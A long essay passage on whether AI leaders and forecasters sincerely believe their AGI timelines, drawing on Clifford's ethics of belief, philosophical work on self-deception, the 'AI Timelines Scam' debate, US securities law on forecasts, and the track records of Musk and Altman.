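A planner can't confess to a bias they never noticed, but they may still deserve blame for it. The best-known argument for blaming sincere people is in Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). Clifford imagines a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old, poorly built ship that has often needed repairs. The owner is worried because people have suggested that the ship may not be seaworthy. But an overhaul would be expensive, so he tells himself that it has survived many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

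The owner did not lie. His reporting distortion, *s*, was zero, and all of the error was in his belief. The English mathematician Clifford still holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". The owner stifled his doubts instead of investigating them. Because he did this knowingly, he is responsible even if by the end he could not have thought otherwise.

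Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely. He thinks the owner is just as guilty and "would only have been not found out", because his guilt depends on how he came to his belief, which later events can't change. By this standard, a founder who talks herself into expecting AGI by 2030 is at fault even if it arrives then. A forecaster who says 2060 after weighing the evidence fairly is not at fault, even if AGI arrives next year.

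In a second story from the essay, agitators on an island publicly accuse some respected citizens of stealing children to teach them a minority religion. The agitators sincerely believe this, but a commission finds the citizens innocent, on evidence the agitators could easily have obtained. Clifford blames the agitators too, and would blame them even if a later inquiry found the citizens guilty. A critic whose dislike of AI companies leads them to call a chief executive a liar is in the same position.

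One could reply that the owner was at fault for what he did rather than for what he believed, since he could have had the ship inspected however sure he was. Clifford agrees that certainty is no excuse for skipping an inspection, but he doubts that someone who badly wants a particular answer can inspect anything fairly. That doubt is a good reason for a company head to let someone else test her timeline, but a weaker reason to blame anyone for the belief itself.

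Clifford's general rule is that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. He also says that people must often act on probabilities before the evidence justifies a belief, so his rule doesn't forbid every AI timeline. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance can prepare for it and still follow the rule, but would break it by avoiding thinking about the other 70%.

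### Blame for a bias one can't see

The shipowner had doubts and suppressed them. Someone with a motivated belief may never have had any, and the philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2004 that such a person is usually not to blame. *Taking Care* (DeWeese-Boyd, 2007) sets out Levy's argument before rejecting it. Levy thinks people can be to blame for deceiving themselves only if they recognise that the subject is important and have some doubt about what they believe. For example, a parent who wants to avoid the trouble of changing schools has a reason to examine the evidence carefully, and to guard against that wish, only if she suspects that the school is doing her child no good. But people who have successfully deceived themselves don't doubt their belief, so Levy expects few of them to meet both conditions.

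DeWeese-Boyd illustrates the problem with Alberta, a manager who is choosing a factory to make her company's clothes. She condemns slavery, but the cheapest factory uses slave labour, and her wish for higher profits leads her to conclude from the evidence that it doesn't. She never suspects that anything is wrong. On Levy's view, she has made an intellectual mistake and deserves no more blame for it than for any other intellectual mistake.

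Levy defends a similar position about moral beliefs. *Expecting Better of the Ignorantly Unreasonable* (2010) disputes it using the example of Mr Potter, who unreasonably believes that he may harm anyone if it benefits him, and harms people with a clear conscience. Levy holds that Potter is not blameworthy, because people can reason only from what they believe, and given Potter's beliefs it would be irrational for him to behave better. An uncomfortable consequence of this view is that people become less blameworthy as they convince themselves more completely.

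To answer Levy, DeWeese-Boyd changes Clifford's story. His "doubtless shipowner" knows the ship's age and repair history but never worries about her. Because he hates the thought of paying for an unnecessary overhaul, he demands much stronger evidence that the ship is unsafe than that she is safe. The case follows Mele's account of self-deception.

DeWeese-Boyd then applies the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's test of control, which Levy himself uses. On this test, people have enough control to be responsible if they could recognise good reasons to act differently in a suitable range of situations, and would act on such a reason in at least one of them. The shipowner who has no doubts passes, because he would probably have looked at the evidence more carefully if he had thought a wreck would ruin him. His desire not to pay therefore didn't make him incapable of being careful.

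Passing in a single imagined situation is a very low bar, though, and shows only that the owner could have checked. To argue that he should have, DeWeese-Boyd relies on the philosopher Ronald Milo's idea of moral negligence, which is failing to take reasonable precautions against doing something one would oneself consider wrong. Clifford's original owner is wilfully negligent, and the owner who has no doubts is inadvertently negligent. The duty to check becomes stricter as the possible harm grows, and it doesn't depend on having doubts. DeWeese-Boyd double-checks his students' grades even when he is certain he entered them correctly. He concludes that blame should depend on how serious the wrong was and how hard the bias would have been to resist.

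Other philosophers think that people can be responsible for a bias they did not intend. Marie van Loon, in a 2018 paper listed by PhilPeople, argues that self-deception as Mele describes it always involves enough responsiveness to reasons for the person to be responsible. Nelkin, in *Responsibility and Self-Deception*, traces the responsibility to a desire to believe something, rather than a desire for it to be true. Her distinction fits AI forecasts well. A campaigner who dreads AGI doesn't want it to arrive in 2030 but may want to believe it will, because an early date makes the campaign more urgent.

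The question matters most when one person's belief puts many others at risk. Galeotti's *The Attribution of Responsibility to Self-Deceivers* gives the example of a government that deceives itself into believing its country faces an imminent nuclear threat. It also notes that philosophers who regard self-deception as intentional sometimes excuse people who are under unusual pressure or only partly aware of what they are doing. A chief executive whose company will run out of money in three months might claim unusual pressure, but that would hardly excuse a forecast repeated over several years.

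Levy's argument is strong for people who had no way of knowing that they might be biased, but much weaker for the head of an AI company. Levy himself agrees that people can be blamed when they "might reasonably be expected" to know that a particular belief could be biased. A founder can see that an early date helps her raise money, even if she notices no bias in her thinking. She also knows that the date matters to other people, and critics have given her reasons to doubt it. The students in the bargaining experiments who thought themselves immune to bias show that knowing this may not change her mind, but it does give her a reason to have somebody else check her forecast.

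### The AI Timelines Scam

These questions became a dispute about AI forecasts in 2019, when Jessica Taylor published the essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that funding and politics were pushing people's estimates too early. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* (Davis, 2025) summarises her claim as that people have an incentive to make up reasons to believe in near-term AGI so that their own projects look important. Taylor used words like "scam" and "lying", but said that most of the deception she meant was hidden from the conscious attention of the people doing it.

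Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected in online comments and then in an essay, *Against Lie Inflation*. He wanted to keep the word "lie" for statements the speaker knows are false. He argued that everyone is biased about something, so if bias counts as lying, nearly everyone is a liar and a listener learns very little from the word.

Counting biased but sincere forecasters as liars would make it harder for a listener to tell who knew better. Suppose that of 100 forecasters, 10 knowingly give a false date, 60 are biased but sincere, and 30 are fair. On Alexander's definition, a listener who learns that a forecaster lied knows she is one of the 10. If the biased forecasters count too, there are 70 liars, and the chance that this one knew better is only 1 in 7. A drawback of Alexander's definition is that 60 of the 90 forecasters who did not lie are biased, so knowing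 that a forecaster didn't lie is poor evidence that her date is any good.

Alexander also worried about the effects of calling biased people liars. He was willing to listen to someone who suggested that he might be biased, but if they called him a liar he would get angry and defend himself. And because there is no clear line between ordinary bias and bias bad enough to count as lying, people would draw the line to suit themselves, calling their opponents liars while treating their friends as decent people with ordinary failings.

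Zack Davis, a writer in the same online community, replied later that year. He agreed that the word has to exclude something to be useful, but thought that people's anger was irrelevant. Using a gentler word for misleading statements doesn't make them less misleading to people who trust the speaker. Davis compared Alexander's worry to asking people to believe something because the alternative would upset them.

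Alexander answered that people make definitions in order to understand one another, rather than discovering them as facts, so it is reasonable to choose them by their effects. He compared this to designing a programming language. If programmers will keep forgetting to end each line with a semicolon, and their programs will crash as a result, that is a good reason not to require semicolons. Alexander has the stronger argument. Whether a founder believed her date is a question of fact. If she did, we still have to choose whether to use the word "liar" for her, and most people would take it to mean that she knew better.

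Davis also argued that the ordinary idea of lying may rest on a false theory of how people deceive one another. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Roderick Long, who invents the word "zaxlebax" and defines it as "a metallic sphere, like the Washington Monument". The monument isn't a metallic sphere, so nobody can use the word as defined without making a mistake. In the same way, people may define lying as conscious deceit but apply the word mostly to people who say convenient things without checking them. Alexander had done something like this in 2014, when he called a politician's misleading statistic a lie. Davis asked how Alexander could have known whether the politician knew it was misleading.

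That is a good question, but it doesn't show that conscious lying is rare. Alexander pointed to guilty criminals who say they are innocent. Merrill Lynch analysts also privately ridiculed shares they were recommending. Davis offered his claim about psychology as speculation, and the experiments on motivated belief don't establish it, since most measured private beliefs and gave people nothing to gain by lying.

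### The case for blaming more than conscious deceit

The best argument on Taylor's and Davis's side is that blaming only those who knew better gives people an incentive not to know. Suppose a founder can raise $10 million by forecasting AGI in 2030, and a colleague's memo has an even chance of convincing her that the date is really 2045. Suppose also that a knowing lie would certainly come out and cost her $20 million. If she reads the memo and it convinces her, her best choice is to say 2045 and give up the $10 million, so reading it leaves her with $5 million on average. If she doesn't read it, she can sincerely say 2030 and keep the full $10 million, which is $5 million more.

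To remove that advantage, investors would have to make her lose at least $5 million for ignoring serious evidence that she could easily have read. Davis wrote more generally that motivated reasoning, unlike a simple mistake, responds to incentives, and that blame is one of them. In the formula *d* = *a*/*c*, blame would raise *c*.

We don't know whether blame works like this, and the test that offered debaters a larger prize for accuracy was too weak to settle it. People who don't notice a bias may not connect it with the penalty. It seems more promising to blame people for things they can see themselves doing, such as leaving the memo unread or never asking for the case against 2030.

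Other people may also come to share the belief. In a paper summarised by PhilArchive, Anna Wehofsits (2023) argues that deceiving oneself and deceiving others can support each other, and that other people may become accomplices in someone's self-deception. Clifford similarly warned that people who don't care whether their own beliefs are true teach others not to tell them the truth. If staff see a founder welcome every argument for 2030 and frown at every argument for 2045, they will probably bring her fewer arguments for 2045.

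### The case against calling bias a lie

Calling bias a lie makes the accusation very hard to answer. Suppose a chief executive forecasts 2030 and is accused of knowingly giving a false date. She can show that her private e-mails give the same date and that her savings depend on it. If she is accused of lying without being aware of it, this evidence doesn't help, because an unconscious liar would have the same e-mails and savings. Her accuser can also treat her denial as a symptom of self-deception. She then has no reason to continue the discussion, and the accusation hasn't helped anyone judge whether 2030 is a sensible date.

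A charge of bias can be easier to test than this, as long as the accuser says what would count against it. The earlier-record test, for example, could count in her favour. The accusation becomes unfalsifiable only when the accuser treats every answer as further proof.

Someone might call a founder a liar in the broad sense and then demand the punishment that fits the narrow one. Davis pointed out that people can abuse the narrow definition too, because a founder who really did lie can use it to claim she was merely optimistic. One member of the community described a workplace whose staff told customers that the product already had a feature it lacked, and that other customers were using it. He thought his colleagues had persuaded themselves that this wasn't lying.

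Alexander and Davis disagreed less than their essays suggest. Alexander said unintentional deception was very bad, and that "bias" was already a word for it. Davis said he too tended to avoid "lie" and "scam" where intent was hard to establish, though he didn't want to excuse motivated reasoning as an ordinary human failing. Their difficulty was that people shrug off an accusation of bias but act on one of lying. Others in the community looked for a term between the two, and one suggested an acronym for "not intentional and not on accident".

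For forecasts, it makes sense to follow Alexander on what counts as a lie and Davis on blame. A founder who sincerely predicts 2030 isn't lying, but she may still be negligent. The law makes its own distinctions between lying, carelessness and honest error.

### Ten minutes or twenty

A commenter on Davis's reply used four examples of someone running late to try to show that people already know roughly where lying ends. The first is a plain lie: an employee tells her boss she was talking to another boss when she wasn't. In the other three, someone tells a friend she will arrive in ten minutes, but the journey will take twenty.

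In one of these, she doesn't think of herself as lying, but if somebody asked her privately, with nothing at stake, she would immediately say twenty. The commenter counts this as a lie, if a harmless one. In the next, she would still say ten. She would have to go through the journey in her head to notice that she had left things out, perhaps because she wanted to be nearly there. The commenter thinks most people would not call this a lie. In the last, she made her estimate carefully and for good reasons, so it is an honest mistake.

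The three cases fit the distinction between *b* and *s*, with a minus sign meaning "sooner":

| What happened | Private answer at once | Private answer after thinking | Tells the friend | *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says ten without checking it against what she knows | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| She believes ten because she left out the delays | 10 | 20 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| She had good reasons to expect ten | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

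The first row shows that *s* can differ from zero without any conscious plan to deceive. The speaker tells her friend something without noticing that she doesn't believe it. Deliberate misreporting requires an aim to mislead, so it is hard to say whether this counts. Still, she could correct herself with only a moment's thought, so she has less excuse than the person in the second row.

For an AI forecaster, the test would be to ask for a date in private, where the answer could neither help nor harm them. If a founder who says 2030 on stage immediately says 2036 to an old friend, her public forecast differs from her belief. If she tells the friend 2030 too, but moves to 2036 after an hour considering the opposing arguments, the problem is in her belief. The commenter thought that Taylor meant to accuse people of this second kind of error, but that most of them had made a reasonable estimate.

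A famous founder always has something at stake when answering a question, since even an old friend may own shares or repeat the answer. But the experiments that paid people for accurate private answers came close to removing the stakes. Debaters still showed bias in those answers. The bargaining students who listed the weaknesses in their own case showed less, which suggests that this kind of thinking can change the private answer. These results make it hard to assume that nearly everyone with an early timeline is in the last row, though they don't show how many are in the second.

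### Taylor's argument after seven years

In 2019, Taylor also doubted that AGI would arrive within 20 years, or by 2039. That forecast can still turn out to be right, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought it probably would. But AI has recently improved faster than most forecasters expected.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Alexander, looks back at a careful forecast that the researcher Ajeya Cotra made in 2020. Cotra used trends in computing power to estimate when AGI would arrive, and her model's median date was 2053. A 2023 update by Tom Davidson moved the median to 2043, and Alexander writes that even this now feels late. He has an interest in that conclusion because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his own median is 2034 (Alexander 2026, *My AI Opinions*). Still, Cotra's report counts against the view that incentives pushed all the estimates in Taylor's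 circle too early, because hers now looks too late.

Fast progress is some evidence that people who forecast early dates were reading the evidence well. Suppose a listener in 2019 thought it equally likely that they were reading it well or badly, and that progress as fast as what followed had a 60% chance if they were reading it well and a 20% chance if they were not. The listener should now be 75% confident that they were reading it well. This weakens Taylor's argument less than it seems to, because her argument was about why people held their beliefs. As with the ship that arrives safely, a good date does not show that a forecaster who believed in it because it brought in funding reasoned well.

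Changes of mind are more useful evidence about her argument. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at an AI safety organisation roughly halved his estimate of the chance that AI would automate all AI research and development within three years. He based the change on that year's results, and it made his own field look less urgent. Someone who wanted an early date badly enough would be expected to keep it whatever happened.

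Forecasters in general have moved their dates both earlier and later. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, early dates became popular after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024 and early 2025. Sceptics gained ground later in 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict that AI would soon accelerate its own development. 80,000 Hours thinks that, up to the sceptical turn, AI itself had "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month". If so, something besides the evidence probably moved the forecasts. Funding alone would not explain shifts in both directions, but fashion might.

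In his 2025 letter to Cade Metz, a New York Times journalist who doubted the early forecasts, Davis summarised Taylor's essay and said he did not know whether she had since changed her mind. He held Metz to much the same standard that Clifford applied to the shipowner, writing that people who look for flaws only in the arguments they dislike are reasoning badly, even if early timelines do turn out to be hype.

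## When does the law punish a forecast that its author believed?

In the United States, investors can sometimes sue a company over a forecast that its chief executive sincerely believed. They have the best chance if the forecast appeared in the documents for a share sale and the company hid how little research supported it. If the chief executive gave the same forecast in an interview, investors would usually have to prove something about the executive's state of mind.

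Securities law, which covers the sale of shares and other investments, addresses sincerity more directly than most law does, because judges have had to decide what a company promises when it writes "we believe".

### Three ways an opinion can mislead

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must usually first file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if this document misstates a material fact or omits one needed to avoid misleading readers. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them.

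The leading case on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from the manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare shares then sued, arguing that its stated opinion was false because the contracts broke the law, but they did not accuse the company of fraud.

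Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, rejected that argument. Someone who says "the coffee is hot" expresses certainty, but adding "I think" admits that they could be wrong. A sincere opinion therefore doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But Kagan described three other ways a company can be liable for an opinion.

Suppose an AI company writes in its registration statement, "We believe we will reach AGI by 2028", and defines AGI clearly. The opinion Omnicare stated was about the present, but the same reasoning applies to a forecast.

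The company may not believe what it wrote. Anyone who says "we believe" asserts at least one fact, that they hold the belief. If the chief executive who approved the sentence privately expects AGI in 2034, that assertion is false and the company can be liable. In the terms used earlier, *s* is −6 years. But if the company does reach AGI by 2028, the investors have no claim, because Kagan reasoned that an opinion that is accidentally right is unlikely to harm anyone. Clifford, by contrast, condemned his shipowner even if the ship arrived safely.

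The opinion may also contain a false fact. Suppose the company writes that it expects AGI by 2028 "because our current model already does 80% of our researchers' work", when the real figure is 20%. It can be liable even if everyone there believed the 80% figure, because section 11 doesn't require intent to deceive.

Finally, the company may leave out facts about the basis for its opinion. Investors expect an opinion in a formal document to rest on a serious inquiry and to fit what the company knows. Kagan's example is a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers have advised the opposite. The AI company would be in a similar position if its chief executive had picked 2028 for a speech and nobody had studied the question, or if its own forecasting team gave AGI by 2028 only a 10% chance. It could be liable for leaving this out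 even if the chief executive sincerely believed the forecast.

A company doesn't have to mention every doubt. Kagan thought it could leave out one junior lawyer's objection to a practice that six senior colleagues had approved, even if the junior lawyer later proved right. By the same reasoning, the AI company could probably leave out one junior researcher's memo arguing for 2045 if six senior researchers had considered the question and expected 2028.

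Precision also matters, because investors would assume that more research lay behind a more specific statement. They would expect more behind "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" than behind "I believe we have enough supply on hand to meet demand", and more behind "AGI by 2028" than behind "AGI in the coming decades". To sue over an omission, investors have to identify the particular facts that the company left out, which Kagan called "no small task".

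Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that the lower court had made a mistake, but thought that a sincere belief should usually be enough. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert to decide how much to investigate, so an expert's opinion implies only that the expert considers its basis sufficient. Otherwise, he warned, investors who lost money on an honest opinion could always complain that the investigation behind it was inadequate.

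Kagan replied that section 11 applies regardless of what the company intended, and that a company knows things about its business that investors can't find out. Her rule suits AI forecasts better than Scalia's does. A founder who wants to believe a forecast for 2028 may also be too easily satisfied with the research supporting it, so under Scalia's rule the same bias could affect both the forecast and the standard for checking it.

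The Court did not decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone. It sent the case back to the lower courts to consider what the company had left out, such as a lawyer's alleged warning that one contract carried "a heightened risk" under the kickback laws.

### Extra protection for forecasts

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour under which investors can't successfully sue over "forward-looking statements" if certain conditions are met. These statements include financial projections, plans for products and the assumptions behind either. "We will reach AGI by 2028" probably qualifies as a plan for a product. A prediction about AI in general, like Musk's claim that it will soon do anything digital, is harder to classify.

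Under § 78u–5 of the U.S. Code, a company can defeat an investor's lawsuit over a forecast in any of three ways. It can show that it labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It can show that the forecast was immaterial. It also wins if the investor fails to prove that the speaker, or the executive who approved the forecast, actually knew it was false or misleading.

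Any one of these is enough, so a company with good warnings may be safe even if its chief executive is lying. According to a 1995 congressional report quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, judges considering the warnings should not examine the speaker's state of mind. On that reading, a chief executive who privately expects 2034 can announce 2028 if the company also lists the important reasons 2028 might be wrong. Congress apparently wanted judges to be able to dismiss weak cases without a long argument about what an executive was thinking.

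The warnings have to be specific, though. An AI company would get little protection from writing only "actual results may differ", and more from warning that its current methods might stop improving or that it might not get enough computing power. What the company knew can still matter. In 2004 a federal appeals court let investors continue a case against Baxter, a medical products company, because its warnings might have left out the most important risks at the time.

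The safe harbour can also cover spoken forecasts if the speaker points listeners to a written list of risks. A chief executive who says "AGI by 2028" on a podcast and forgets to mention such a list may still escape liability, because it is difficult for an investor to prove that the executive actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour does not require the company to correct a forecast that its chief executive later stops believing, but repeating the forecast would count as a new statement.

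Immaterial forecasts include much of what courts call "puffery", sales talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A company that writes "we are making exciting progress towards AGI" is unlikely to be liable even if its chief executive thinks progress has stalled. Kagan contrasted puffery with a "determinate, verifiable statement", such as a claim that a company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. "AGI by 2028" has a date, but nobody can verify it if the company hasn't defined AGI. So a company can reduce its legal risk by leaving AGI undefined, which also makes its forecast less informative.

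The safe harbour protects only companies that already have to file regular reports with the SEC, and only against private lawsuits. The SEC and prosecutors can still bring cases over a forecast.

### The AI companies going public

Congress excluded from the safe harbour any forecast made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A second safe harbour, which covers claims under the Securities Act, including section 11 claims, has the same exclusion.

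The exclusion applies to the AI companies that filed to go public in 2026. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the sale as an initial public offering. So does the cover of SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 20 May, a few months after the company took over xAI. OpenAI said in June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. If any of these companies gave a date for AGI in its IPO documents, the statutory safe harbour would not protect that forecast unless the SEC used its power to lift the exclusion. Once listed, a company can use the safe harbour for later forecasts.

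A company going public can still use the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an older defence that judges developed, and so can a private company. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, explains that the defence generally requires adequate warnings and no intent to deceive investors, though the exact standard varies between courts. During an IPO, it gives some protection to a company that believed its forecast, but much less to one that lied.

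Suppose that an AI company forecasts "AGI by 2028", that the forecast is material and fails, and that investors sue. The likely results are:

| What lies behind the forecast | In IPO documents | After listing, with meaningful warnings | After listing, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive privately expects 2034 | Liable | Protected | Liable if investors can prove it |
| The chief executive believes it, but nobody checked and the company hides this | May be liable, depending on the warnings | Protected | Probably protected |
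| The chief executive believes it after a thorough but biased study | Probably not liable | Protected | Protected |

Most companies avoid the risk by saying less. The law professor Amanda Rose argued in a letter to the SEC that the IPO exclusion has in practice stopped nearly all public disclosure of managers' projections in IPOs, and that this harms investors. Her argument also matters for the two-audience test, which compares what a person tells different audiences. If a founder predicts AGI by 2028 on a podcast, lawyers would advise leaving the date out of the prospectus, the part of the registration statement that investors receive, even if the founder is completely sincere. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the founder doubts the forecast. A prospectus that contradicted the podcast would be much better evidence.

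Time limits further reduce the legal risk of distant forecasts. Investors generally have at most three years after an offering to sue under section 11. If a company forecast AGI by 2036 in a 2026 prospectus, that period would end in 2029, seven years before anyone could check the forecast. Investors could sue before then over facts the company had left out, but they would first have to find out about them.

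### Claims about the present

The safe harbour doesn't cover false claims about what a company's technology can already do. In a 2001 review, the law firm Paul Weiss counted 14 cases in 15 months where courts refused to apply the safe harbour because the company had described the present or the past.

Several well-known AI enforcement cases concern such claims. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that between 2019 and 2023 the company did not have the AI it described. It did not object that Delphia's predictions were wrong. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Both settled without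 admitting or denying the findings, so no court had to rule on them.

A criminal case followed in April 2025. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of falsely telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases automatically. According to the indictment, the automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million. The charges were allegations, and he was presumed innocent.

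The alleged evidence of what Saniger knew is unusually direct. Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate, and prosecutors said Saniger restricted access to it and told employees to keep the figure secret. If he had told investors only that the app would be fully automated within two years, prosecutors would have had to show that he didn't expect this. A low automation rate would not have been enough, since a founder can sincerely expect rapid improvement.

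AGI forecasts often come with claims about the present, such as how much of a company's code its AI writes. Investors who doubt a forecast's date may find a better legal case by checking those claims instead.

### Does a sincerity defence reward not looking?

If investors have to prove that a founder actually knew her forecast was false, she is safer not finding out. The founder who could raise $10 million by forecasting AGI in 2030 gained $5 million on average by not reading her colleague's memo, and a rule that punished only knowing lies would leave that incentive in place.

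Investors who sue for securities fraud, rather than under section 11 of the Securities Act, must usually show that the speaker intended to deceive them or was reckless. Recklessness means much more than carelessness. Roughly, the danger of misleading people has to be so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. A founder who repeated her forecast of 2030 after her whole research team had told her it was impossible might be reckless, but one who had never asked them probably would not be.

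Recklessness is not enough for liability where the safe harbour applies, because Congress required actual knowledge. Congress also drew this distinction in its rule on how defendants share damages, which does not count reckless conduct as knowingly breaking the law.

Courts can also treat wilful blindness as a kind of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Clifford's original shipowner comes close to meeting this test, since he suspected that the ship was unsafe and stifled his doubts, but DeWeese-Boyd's shipowner does not, because he never had any doubts. The founder with the memo is wilfully blind only if she thought it very likely that the memo would prove her wrong and left it unread for that reason.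 It is less clear whether wilful blindness would satisfy the safe harbour's requirement of actual knowledge.

*Omnicare* goes further, because investors don't have to show that the founder suspected anything. Suppose she puts her 2030 forecast in a registration statement without mentioning that she ignored serious evidence against it, and a successful lawsuit would cost the company she owns $20 million. If the chance of losing the lawsuit is above one in four, the expected loss is more than the $5 million she gained by not reading the memo, so leaving it unread is no longer worthwhile.

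She could instead disclose that she has not examined the case for a later date. If investors know that examining it would have an even chance of changing her mind, they might give her half as much, or $5 million. She would then gain nothing by not reading the memo. Disclosure works only if investors read it and take it seriously, and many do not. The study of stock recommendations found that small investors often follow advice without allowing for an obvious conflict of interest.

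Courts have also applied *Omnicare*'s test to fraud claims, though Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* presents it as an awkward fit. Under section 11, an omission alone can be enough for liability, but in a fraud case investors must also prove the speaker's state of mind. So even when the test is applied to a forecast made in an interview, the speaker still benefits from not having looked into the facts behind it.

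Even under section 11, a company can do everything the law expects and still publish a biased forecast. A founder could commission a long study, read every memo and find a reason to dismiss each argument for 2045. If she disclosed the main objections, investors would have little basis for a claim, though *b* could still be −10 years. *Omnicare* works best against failures that judges can check in documents, such as a missing study or an undisclosed internal forecast, because judges can't measure how fairly someone weighed the evidence.

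Securities law also protects only people who buy or sell investments. A student who changes careers because of an AGI forecast can't sue under section 11, and neither can a government that rushes through a law. The US Constitution strongly protects political speech, including much that is false. A chief executive's essay could still be securities fraud if it misled investors about the company. But these rules don't cover most essays about the future of AI, or most warnings by campaigners who have no shares to sell.

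## Do AI leaders believe the dates they give?

Most AI leaders probably believe that powerful AI is coming at roughly the time they say, but the evidence is much better for some than for others. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave nearly the same date before he had a company to promote. Elon Musk has given so many dates, with so little explanation, that he may not have a settled belief in any of them.

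Readers can use interviews, essays and posts to check whether an AI leader gave their dates before they had an incentive to give them, whether the dates changed with the audience, and whether the leader defined the event clearly enough for anyone to tell if it has happened. These sources rarely show what the leader thinks in private.

### Elon Musk

In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and that in five years AI's total computing would exceed that of all humans together. His company xAI was then raising $6 billion, a round it announced the following month.

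The first part of his prediction was wrong. At the end of 2025 no AI was better than the best people at everything, or even at mathematics. On a narrow reading, though, he was less than a year early. An unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). An AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Both are Millennium Prize problems that no mathematician had solved.

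On a broad reading, the guess is still wrong. Marcus points out that AI makes things up and has not written a prize-worthy novel. He also says that AI has solved few if any of the ten challenges he set in 2024. The research firm Forrester objects, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that several of his challenges describe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, rather than AGI. That is a good objection to using his list as a test for AGI, but it doesn't help Musk much. "Smarter than any one human" means beating the best person in each field, so hard tests are fair.

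In August 2026, Musk said AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. SpaceX already owned xAI when he said this, and had filed to sell shares to the public. The forecast's deadline is still a year away. Marcus thinks Musk just moved the date back, and the timing mostly supports him. Musk's predicted date was about 20 months away in April 2024, and nearly 29 months later his new one was 16 months away.

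Musk's other recent dates are looser. In July 2026 he said AI might surpass human intelligence within five years (Ingham 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). In September he said it could outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). All three views could be consistent if "human intelligence" in July meant the combined intelligence of all people, but he didn't explain how they fit together.

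Musk was giving early dates before he founded xAI in 2023. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. He had no AI company to promote at the time, though he was selling Tesla cars on the promise that they would soon drive themselves. So xAI can't have created his belief that AI would come soon. But he used "five years" in 2020, 2024 and 2026, each time for a slightly different event, so it looks more like a figure of speech than an estimate.

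Musk's failure to answer Marcus's two offers to bet a million dollars is very weak evidence of whether he believes his dates. Ingham describes Musk as a trillionaire, so the stake would be about a millionth of his wealth, equivalent to ten cents for someone with savings of $100,000. The money would have given him little reason to accept or refuse, even if he was certain of the outcome.

Marcus also argues that Musk's errors are always ones that raise his companies' share prices. Musk's forecasts about driverless cars support this. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised that there would be a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. This record is good evidence of distortion, but it can't show whether he believed the dates.

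### Sam Altman

In January 2025, Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made three statements about AGI that are compatible, though they can easily seem contradictory. He wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Then, after rumours spread that OpenAI already had AGI, he posted that the company had not built it and would not deploy it the next month. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that he told people to cut their expectations "100x".

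A person who expects AGI in 2028 could sincerely say all of this. Knowing how to build something is different from having built it, and the third statement was only about the following month. That statement does show that Altman doesn't always exaggerate, but a chief executive has a selfish reason to deny such a wild rumour, since customers who expect AGI in February will be disappointed with an ordinary product.

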